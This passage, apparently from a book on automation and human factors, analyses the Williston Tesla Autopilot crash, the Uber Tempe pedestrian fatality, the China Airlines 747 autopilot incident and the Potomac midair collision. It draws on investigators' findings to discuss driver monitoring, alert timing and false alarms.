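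A similar argument applies to Williston. Autopilot worked well nearly all the time, and people who supervise a reliable machine come to trust it and stop checking. The design depended on the driver checking constantly but let him stop for minutes at a time, so his inattention was a predictable result.

Psychologists had evidence for the claim about supervision long before Autopilot went on sale. The NTSB cites *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a computer simulation in 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability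 were missing many more of the system's failures than the others.

When monitoring was their only task, however, the participants caught the failures efficiently with either kind of system. This makes the comparison with Williston less direct, because the Tesla driver was also supposed to be only monitoring. A driver with free hands and feet can still easily find something else to do, but nobody knows whether this one did. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or computer, but his phone and one of his laptops were too damaged to examine conclusively.

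Evidence from cars suggests that long lapses of attention are unusual. In a General Motors study that NHTSA cites, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, even when the car controlled both speed and steering. NHTSA called a distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". Even uncommon lapses matter for design, because they will happen to someone if enough people drive enough miles.

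The driver's habits also mattered. He had eight speeding violations in about five years and had set Autopilot to nine miles per hour over the limit. A more cautious person might have used the same car safely. But a manufacturer that sells to the public has to expect incautious drivers, so his record does not excuse the design.

The reanalysis is weaker at explaining what went wrong in the driver's mind. Banks and colleagues classify his error as a failure to activate the right schema, which implies that he knew Autopilot needed watching and lapsed. But they also argue that months of good performance had given him a false idea of what Autopilot could do. A reminder might help a driver who has lapsed, but it would do little for one who believes the car can see everything.

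Banks and colleagues also leave out the truck driver. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed his failure to give way first, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance. Banks and colleagues say their conclusion is in line with the NTSB's, but they call designer error the primary cause, which goes further than the Board did.

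### Why two agencies read the same data differently

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect. It wrote that the crash appeared to involve an extended distraction, and that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. It did not name a cause or use the words "human error" in its report, although Banks and colleagues say that it blamed human error. In September 2017 the NTSB criticised the design.

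NHTSA had to decide whether the cars had a safety defect, which could have led to a recall. Under US law, an unreasonable risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a defect. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA judged that the company's safeguards dealt with the unreasonable part of that risk. The NTSB only had to explain the crash and recommend ways to prevent another, so it could criticise a design that met the legal standard.

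NHTSA compared the Tesla with other cars of its time, and its emergency braking was as good as theirs. The NTSB instead compared what Autopilot required of drivers with what people can reliably do. It also objected that the software let drivers use the steering function on any road with clear lane markings, although Tesla's manual restricted it to highways with entry and exit ramps. Highway 27A had junctions and private driveways. The car had map data that distinguished such roads from the highways the manual allowed, so Tesla could have enforced its own restriction.

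Christopher Hart, a Board member, added that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" might suggest they did not need to pay attention. He thought the crash showed what can happen when companies add automation "because we can".

NHTSA also had evidence in Tesla's favour that crashes that set off the airbags had fallen by almost 40 per cent per mile after Tesla installed automatic steering. But this figure covered all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it could not show that Autopilot made driving safer. Robohub's *NHTSA ODI report exonerates Tesla in fatal crash* (2017) noted that the regulator had recently been much stricter with comma.ai, a smaller developer of driver assistance. NHTSA had told comma.ai that saying drivers remained responsible was not enough.

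### Driver monitoring since 2016

Tesla changed the warnings four months after the crash. Under the new software, a driver who triggered three warnings on one trip lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. The Williston driver had heard the chime six times, so this rule would probably have switched Autopilot off before he reached the truck. Above 45 miles per hour, though, drivers could still take their hands off the wheel for two or three minutes before the first warning. The NTSB contrasted Autopilot with a United Nations regulation due to take effect in early 2018. That regulation would require lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute.

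The Board also asked manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Some were already using cameras, such as the infrared one in the 2018 Cadillac CT6 that tracked the position of the driver's head. A camera comes closer than a wheel sensor to measuring attention, although a person can face the road while thinking about something else.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, also hit a truck crossing its path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. NHTSA later opened an investigation of Autopilot and reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond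 to.

This time the regulator reached much the same view as the NTSB had in 2017. NHTSA (2024) concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on drivers did not suit a system that did so much of the driving, and that this mismatch had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

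Drivers still stop paying attention. In September 2026 a member of Congress asked NHTSA to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the agency had tested the cars' cabin cameras against drivers who cover them or wear sunglasses or hats. The concern extends to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers must still supervise.

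It is still hard to tell how many crashes better monitoring prevents, because a crash count means little without the number of miles driven with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect that mileage, which is growing quickly. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise alone. According to Claims Journal, the NTSB said in April 2026 that hands-free systems do not improve safety.

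Individual crashes can also be misread. After a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). That November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal filings listed one of the two systems as engaged, but redactions limited what the public could learn from the filings.

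## Tempe, 2018: an automated car that detected a pedestrian and did not alert its operator

At Tempe, the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The crucial information was on board but did not reach the person who needed it, as at Kegworth and unlike at Williston, where neither the driver nor the car registered the truck. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's recordings to reconstruct what its software did after the sensors detected her.

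### An experimental car with one operator

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system that used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Uber designed the system to do all the driving on routes it had mapped in advance, unlike Tesla's Autopilot, which only assists a driver. Because the system was still likely to make mistakes, an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator also recorded unusual events on a tablet.

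On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap of a test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The street lamps were on. In a test at the same hour four days later, a police officer in a car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. However, the driver was going only 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

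### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

To decide whether to slow down, the software had to predict the path of each object around the car from the object's type and past positions. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, for example, it generally predicted that the object would continue along that lane. But each time it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions, which left a single position and no way to calculate a direction of travel. It treated objects of unknown type, labelled "other", as stationary.

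The table shows Herzberg's path from the car's left towards its lane. The Board gave the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Metres from impact point | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 80 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
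| 3.9 | 74 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 48 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 4 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

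Even if the software had recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, so it would still have needed an unbroken series of her positions to work out where she was going.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. Within 0.3 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber also intended the delay to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

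After the pause, the software could brake at up to 0.71 g (71 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity), but only if that would prevent the collision. By then, braking that hard could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

From about six seconds before impact, the operator was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up one second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no activity, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

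### How early an alert would have had to come

Suppose an operator takes 1.5 seconds to look up, see the hazard and press the brake, then brakes at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), the rate police found the car could achieve at the site. At 44 miles per hour, the car covers 19.7 metres every second.

- While the operator reacts, the car travels 19.7 × 1.5, or about 29.5 metres.
- While the car brakes, it travels 19.7² ÷ (2 × 9), or about 21.5 metres.

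The car therefore needs 51 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.6 seconds at its original speed. The operator would have needed an alert at least 2.6 seconds before impact, or 3.6 seconds if reacting took a second longer.

The Board was more cautious. It calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The car also takes 2.1 seconds to stop. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so in theory the operator could have started braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact.

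Alerting the operator when the software registered the emergency would therefore have been too late, because only 1.2 seconds remained. A useful alert had to come while the software was still predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. At that stage, it could have reported that the software kept reclassifying something ahead, though not that a collision was coming. An alert at 3.8 seconds would have left the operator 2.7 seconds to react. However, an experimental system might give the same alert for many harmless objects.

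The Volvo's own safety equipment could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise commands from one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. If the driver did nothing, the car would have braked automatically, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also ran a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

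The car did not have to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg. Police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear, according to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022). At a normal walking pace, that takes about half a second.

### Failed exchanges in the car and the company

Some of the failed exchanges in this crash were between parts of the same computer system. The software that predicted Herzberg's path received each new classification without her past positions, which makes the exchange an incomplete transaction. The car did not alert the operator for more than five seconds after detecting her, which makes that exchange an absent transaction.

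The alert at 0.2 seconds is harder to code. It was appropriate and the operator did not misunderstand it, but it came too late to help. None of the four kinds of transaction failure covers lateness, an awkward gap in a scheme for studying emergencies that last a few seconds. An analyst would have to code the alert as effectively absent.

Another absent transaction was a warning about the operator's inattention. A camera facing the driver's seat recorded every glance at the console, but it did not alert the operator or anyone else. Supervisors could watch the video afterwards but rarely did.

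Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, but its engineers had not built that expectation into the software. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The failure to pass this knowledge on to the software lasted months, so an awareness network of the car's last few seconds would not show it.

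### Eight methods applied to one crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analysed the crash with eight methods to see which would best suit UK road investigators. They worked from the NTSB's preliminary report and news coverage, so some of their details differ from the final findings.

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a guide for policymakers based on the same comparison, explains why the work was done. The UK had specialist branches to investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for roads, where about 1,700 people died each year. The government had given the RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, £480,000 to lead a trial of new ways to investigate road collisions.

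The method closest to distributed awareness was EAST, which uses task, social and information networks. To study a possible future accident, analysts look at what would happen if links in these networks broke. For an accident that has already happened, they look for broken nodes: tasks, agents or pieces of information that did not work as they should have.

| Network | Broken nodes | Example from the crash |
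|---|---|---|
| Task | 9 of 16 | The car did not warn the operator to take over. |
| Information | 8 of 26 | The software had trouble classifying the pedestrian. |
| Social | 5 of 19 | The sign telling pedestrians not to cross was small and unlit. |

More than half of the tasks failed, compared with about a quarter of the agents, but this difference means little because it depends on how finely the analyst divides each network. Reading the sign, finding a safe place to cross and checking for traffic are separate tasks, but they all belong to the pedestrian, who is a single agent in the social network.

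Broken-node analysis also fits rather poorly with the theory of distributed awareness. Stanton and colleagues argued in 2006 that the links between agents matter more than the agents themselves. Counting broken nodes means counting failed parts, which the theory was meant to avoid.

HFACS, another of the eight methods, sorts failures into fixed categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. Stanton and colleagues recorded the driver "losing situation awareness" of the road as a perceptual error. Although they are leading advocates of distributed awareness, they attributed this loss to one person, apparently because HFACS has a category for individual errors of perception.

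### Why the researchers recommended AcciMap

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, a method that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997. The analyst first draws an actor map, which arranges everyone who shared responsibility for safety in levels, from the equipment and the road up to governments and international bodies. The analyst then identifies what each actor did or failed to do that contributed to the accident, and links these contributions with arrows.

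For Tempe, the actor map had 19 actors on eight levels, and the AcciMap had 39 decisions, actions and events. The lack of national and international standards for testing automated cars was near the top. California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor had then encouraged the company to test in Arizona. Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's braking system and the operator's several simultaneous tasks were lower down. At street level, the central reservation had a paved area that looked like part of a crossing, and signs telling people not to cross. The city has since replaced the paving with rocks.

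The researchers drew up 21 possible recommendations, with at least one for each level. They included new testing laws, a fence along the central reservation, two drivers who swap tasks regularly, and a rule that phones go in the glovebox before the car moves.

The table shows how the eight methods scored on two of the four sets of criteria. One was how many of six levels, from equipment to government, a method covers. The other was how many of Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation it can represent. One of these principles is that accidents have several interacting causes.

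| Method | What the analyst produces | Levels, of 6 | Principles, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Linked decisions and events at every level | 6 | 6 |
| STAMP-CAST | A diagram of who controls what, and where control failed | 6 | 5 |
| EAST | Task, social and information networks | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree | The conditions that combined to cause the accident | 4 | 5 |
| HFACS | Failures sorted into fixed categories | 4 | 5 |
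| STEP | A timeline with a row for each actor | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | The system's functions and how variations in them combine | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-Tie | Causes on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | 3 | 4 |

AcciMap also tied with fault trees for first place on methodological criteria and came first on practical ones, such as how long a method takes to learn and apply. EAST can produce complicated diagrams, and an EAST analysis begins with an AcciMap anyway.

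The scores make the comparison look stronger than it is. Rasmussen devised both AcciMap and the principles, so the method's good score on them is unsurprising, as Stanton and colleagues acknowledge. They scored the practical criteria from their own experience. They also admit that most of the methods have little or no evidence of reliability (whether different analysts get the same result) or validity (whether the method finds the real causes), which they consider arguably the most important criteria.

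The recommendation still makes sense for a national investigation branch, which needs a method that many investigators can use and that can lead to changes in law and company policy. But AcciMap is poor at showing how information changed from one second to the next. It can show that the software misclassified Herzberg, but it can't easily show that each reclassification erased her past positions. An analyst needs a timeline or a network of exchanges to show that.

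### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, looked for patterns in the crash that might recur in other AI systems. The evidence came from 48 documents, including the NTSB's investigation files, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. Macrae coded them, grouped the codes into 24 patterns of failure and sorted those into five sources of risk:

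- **Structural** risks come from how the parts of a system depend on one another. The safety of Uber's cars relied on constant human vigilance.
- **Organisational** risks come from how people manage and supervise the work. One example is "invisible automation", such as the pause in braking that nobody told the operator about.
- **Technological** risks come from the design of the machine. Macrae calls the loss of past positions "hazard masking", because it hid the fact that Herzberg was crossing.
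- **Epistemic** risks come from gaps in what an organisation knows. Uber's test cars reportedly produced worrying incidents faster than its staff could review them.
- **Cultural** risks come from shared values and habits. Uber reportedly put great weight on the number of miles its cars drove themselves.

Macrae mainly adds an account of how these risks reinforced one another. According to press reports, the pressure for more miles contributed to Uber's decision to use one operator per car instead of two. In November 2017, managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers restricted emergency braking. A few days before the crash, a manager recommended, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary."

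These reports offer a plausible reason for design choices that the NTSB mostly describes in technical terms. But some of the reports rely on unnamed sources, and a decision made a few days after a target was set may not have resulted from it. Macrae also built the categories from this one crash, so the fact that they fit it doesn't test them. Macrae calls the framework provisional and suggests trying it on failures in healthcare and finance.

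### The Board's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

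There are good reasons to blame the operator, whom prosecutors later charged. Uber had trained her for the job, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The company banned phone use at the wheel, but her phone was already streaming a television show when the car reached the public road. The driver at Williston, by contrast, may only have been daydreaming. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake.

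However, the Board also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, citing some of the same research as it had after Williston. If so, Uber should have expected operators to stop watching, and it had direct evidence that some did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It checked operators infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

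Uber had also removed a second operator, who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the television show. Until autumn 2017, this operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver, arguing that the new tablet made it simple enough. The change let Uber put more cars on the road.

The statement of probable cause barely mentions the software. It omits the misclassification and the pause in braking, though both appear in the detailed findings. The Board concluded that Uber had not managed the risk from software that could not predict a pedestrian's path, and that Uber's limits on emergency braking had made testing more dangerous. It also found that Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The official report therefore contains much of the systems researchers' argument, but someone who read only the probable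 cause would learn that the operator was distracted and the company careless, not that the car had detected Herzberg.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Its engineers had changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They had also removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

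Uber also restored some of the missing exchanges of information. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could stay on. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Two people again sat in each car, and any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. A new safety department, separate from the development teams, took over operator training.

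Uber reported that removing the pause had not led to more unnecessary hard braking, but it had tested the change only at speeds up to 25 miles per hour. At that speed, the car can stop in about 7 metres, a third of the distance it needed at Tempe.

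## Why automation detects a hazard and does not tell the operator

At Tempe, the car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before it alerted its operator. Similar gaps between detection and warning occur in aircraft and control towers, for several reasons. A machine may discard a reading as uncertain, or correct for a problem without reporting it. It may hold back an alert until the danger crosses a threshold, display it where nobody is looking, or give it too late for anyone to act. These faults need different remedies. A louder alarm would help if nobody is looking at the display, but not if the software has already discarded the reading.

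### Readings that the machine rejects

Software has to reject some of its data, because sensors fail and acting on every reading would be dangerous. On Air France 447, the computers were right to reject the false airspeeds, but the displays did not report the fault. At Tempe, the software dropped the pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. In both cases the rejection was itself useful information, because it meant that a sensor had failed, in the first case, or that something ahead was hard to identify, in the second.

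Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* explains that Boeing designed the 737 MAX to alert the crew if its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which happens only when one is malfunctioning. The alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. DeFazio and Larsen, two members of Congress, wrote that Boeing kept building aircraft with the fault and concealed it from regulators, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

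The missing alert's role in the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, is easy to overstate. DeFazio and Larsen name a flight-control system called MCAS, not the missing alert, as one of the main systems behind the crashes. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* (this Stanton is a congressman, not the human factors researcher) quotes the members as saying that they had raised the matter as one of accountability, not because they believed it was a safety issue. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. That requirement makes sense because a pilot who believes that an alert works can take its silence as evidence that the sensors agree, so an alert that pilots wrongly believe works may be worse than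 none.

### The autopilot that hid its own effort

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not control the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left.

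The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the positions of the wheel and the wings from the flight recorder.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10.12.30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10.13.10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10.13.43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10.13.58 | Near the limit | Level |
| 10.14.33 | 22° left | 23° right |
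| 10.14.50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank hardly changed for more than a minute, while the autopilot tripled its correction. Once the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll, turned upside down, and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, and only two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

The flight engineer had told the crew about the engine, and the first officer had pointed out that the aircraft was losing speed. They did not notice how little control the autopilot had left. The wheel was turning in front of them, but they were concentrating on the engine and the airspeed. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. But it also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked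 the approaching onset of the loss of control" (quoted in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*).

A message when the wheel reached 20 degrees would have come 100 seconds before the aircraft was banked at 64 degrees. That was long enough to apply rudder, which the captain never did before losing control. The message would only have had to report that the autopilot was turning the wheel much further than usual, without diagnosing the engine.

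### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman, the psychologist who classified action slips, used this incident to defend automation in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He argued that accidents happen because automatic equipment does its job without giving the people in charge adequate feedback, not because there is too much automation, as critics claimed. His retelling suggests that the crew had no time to find out what was wrong, but they already knew that an engine had failed. His argument still holds despite this correction, because the autopilot did not show the crew how hard it was working.

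Norman compares a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot with one who hands them to a first officer. From the captain's point of view, both arrangements automate the flying. The autopilot compensates for a fault silently, but a first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", which would give the captain a reason to investigate.

On another flight, a remark by the second officer helped the crew discover a fuel leak. He had noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although all three engines were drawing from a different tank, and he mentioned it without knowing the cause. The captain then saw that the control wheel was tilted to the right, and when the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tried to roll. Fuel was pouring from a wing. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation in a Boeing 727 simulator. The second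 officer again failed to notice the tilted wheel, even though he had read the incident report. This was only one informal trial, but it suggests that telling crews to watch the wheel is a poor substitute for an alert.

Norman also describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which automation played no part. The captain may have been incapacitated, or even dead, during the approach. He did not answer the first officer's callouts, but he rarely answered them on other flights either. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

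Norman argues from the Cape Cod crash that the harm comes from missing feedback, whether or not a machine is involved. The crash also weakens the comparison with a first officer, because it shows that human colleagues can fail to give feedback too. The cabin crew at Kegworth did not mention the flames, and the pilot flying on Air France 447 did not say until the last minute of the flight that he had been pulling back. The talkative first officer is still a good model for designers, although real crews do not always behave that way.

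Norman's explanation for the missing feedback is convincing. A designer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. The device works without reporting its effort, and the crew needs the report only when something unexpected happens. Norman wanted feedback closer to the conversation of a good crew, continual but unobtrusive, rather than an alarm on every instrument, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. A designer could easily program an autopilot to report a growing correction, but recognising an anomaly that no designer had thought of would take a much more capable machine.

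### Alerts before the Washington collision

A helicopter and an airliner collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River near Washington in January 2025. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes what various systems did, or would have done, in the minute before the collision. Entries marked "simulated" come from the investigators' reconstructions.

| Seconds before collision | Alert | Why it did not help |
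|---|---|---|
| 59 and 35 (simulated) | Spoken alerts giving the airliner's crew the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height | The airliner did not have this equipment. |
| 48 (simulated) | An alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets | The pilots were probably not looking at them. |
| 26 | A conflict alert in the control tower | The controller questioned the helicopter crew but did not warn either crew of the danger. |
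| 20 | "Traffic, traffic" in the airliner's cockpit | It did not say where the traffic was. |
| None | A command to the airliner's crew to climb or descend | The system does not give commands so close to the ground. |

An altitude threshold prevented the airliner's collision-avoidance system from commanding the pilots to climb or descend. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the system first announces traffic, then commands a climb or descent if the threat grows. Pilots learn to obey a command immediately but not to manoeuvre on an announcement alone. During a descent, the system gives no commands below 900 feet.

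Designers chose the cut-off to prevent nuisance alerts, because early versions could command an arriving aircraft to avoid one waiting on the ground. Newer transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the cut-off. When investigators simulated a newer system, ACAS Xa, with a cut-off of 300 feet, the risk of a near collision in these circumstances fell by more than 90 per cent. However, a simulation of one encounter cannot show how many unnecessary commands a lower cut-off would produce on ordinary approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to find out whether the change would be safe before requiring it.

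An alert on the Army pilots' tablets would have been in the wrong place. The pilots strapped the tablets to their thighs, below their normal instrument scan, and were flying low over a city at night in night-vision goggles. They could not have heard an alert over the noise because the tablets' sound did not go to their helmets. According to the NTSB's *Human Performance Operations Presentation* (2026), it is not known whether the tablets were on and set to give alerts.

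The airliner's pilots received a "Traffic, traffic" alert, but it left them too much to do. They had to find the helicopter on a display, then look for it outside in the dark, while turning to line up with the runway. They apparently saw it about one second before the collision. The simulated spoken alert would have started about 40 seconds earlier than "Traffic, traffic" and indicated where to look.

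### Why silence can be reasonable

The best argument for holding back alerts is that most of them would be false. This is true even of a very accurate detector if real hazards are rare. Suppose that one object in 100,000 is a hazard, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of hazards and wrongly flags one harmless object in 1,000. Among 10 million objects:

- There are 100 hazards, and the detector flags 99 of them.
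- There are 9,999,900 harmless objects, and it flags about 10,000 of them.
- The share of alerts that are true is 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000), or just under 1 per cent.

If a car passed 1,000 objects an hour, its driver would hear a false alarm about once an hour and a true one about once every 100 hours. Detecting the 1 per cent of hazards that the system still misses would barely change this ratio, because harmless objects cause nearly all the alerts.

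A designer can raise the threshold for an alert. If that cut false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless objects but reduced the share of hazards caught to 80 per cent, 44 per cent of alerts would be true, and the detector would miss 20 hazards instead of one. Or the machine could wait for a second check before giving an alert. If the two checks were independent and equally accurate, about 91 per cent of alerts would be true, and the machine would still catch 98 of the 100 hazards. But if the first check misclassifies an odd-looking object, the second is likely to do the same, and waiting takes time that the operator may need.

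In the half-hour before the Washington collision, conflict alerts were audible during 18 of the tower controller's radio transmissions. The NTSB cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 such alerts at 22 air traffic control facilities. Controllers near airports did not respond to 44 per cent of the alerts. When controllers did act on a conflict, they acted before the alert in 67 per cent of cases. An estimated 81 to 87 per cent of the alerts were nuisance alerts.

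Many of those nuisance alerts were correct. The aircraft were converging, but the controller already knew or the conflict resolved itself. A more accurate detector would still issue these alerts unless it also had data on what the controller had already done.

It is less clear that distrust of alarms contributed to the Washington collision. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, calls desensitisation "a concern". But the controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He asked the Army crew whether they had the airliner in sight. The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Presentation* (2026) concludes that he should have issued a safety alert to both crews. He had already approved the Army crew's request to keep clear of the airliner by sight, so he may have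 thought the conflict was under control. Frequent unnecessary alerts could have encouraged that belief, but so could the many earlier occasions when pilots had kept clear successfully.

### Making alerts more informative

The tower's alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Three algorithms could trigger it, some by predicting the aircraft's paths and others from their current positions, and the controller had to work out the urgency. An FAA manager testified that the software could use a different colour or sound for each algorithm. The NTSB recommended alerts that reflect severity, and expected them to speed up responses to the most critical conflicts. This is reasonable, but the investigators did not test it on controllers. A different signal for each algorithm would also not fully show severity, since the same algorithm could predict both distant and imminent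 conflicts.

Better data can reduce unnecessary alerts without making the system less safe. ACAS Xa uses the positions and velocities that other aircraft broadcast, as well as their replies to its own signals. In FAA studies of simulated encounters, it gave 65 per cent fewer alerts than the older system and improved safety by 20 per cent. In the Washington collision, it would have announced the traffic eight seconds earlier. Its standards were complete in 2018, but no airline was using it when the NTSB published its findings.

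An alert can also convey how certain the machine is. A detector whose alerts are correct 1 per cent of the time should not sound the same alarm as one that is nearly always right. The message "Unidentified object ahead" requires only a glance from the operator, and it is accurate even if the object is harmless. But it could become a nuisance if it appeared once an hour for months.

### When to alert and when to act

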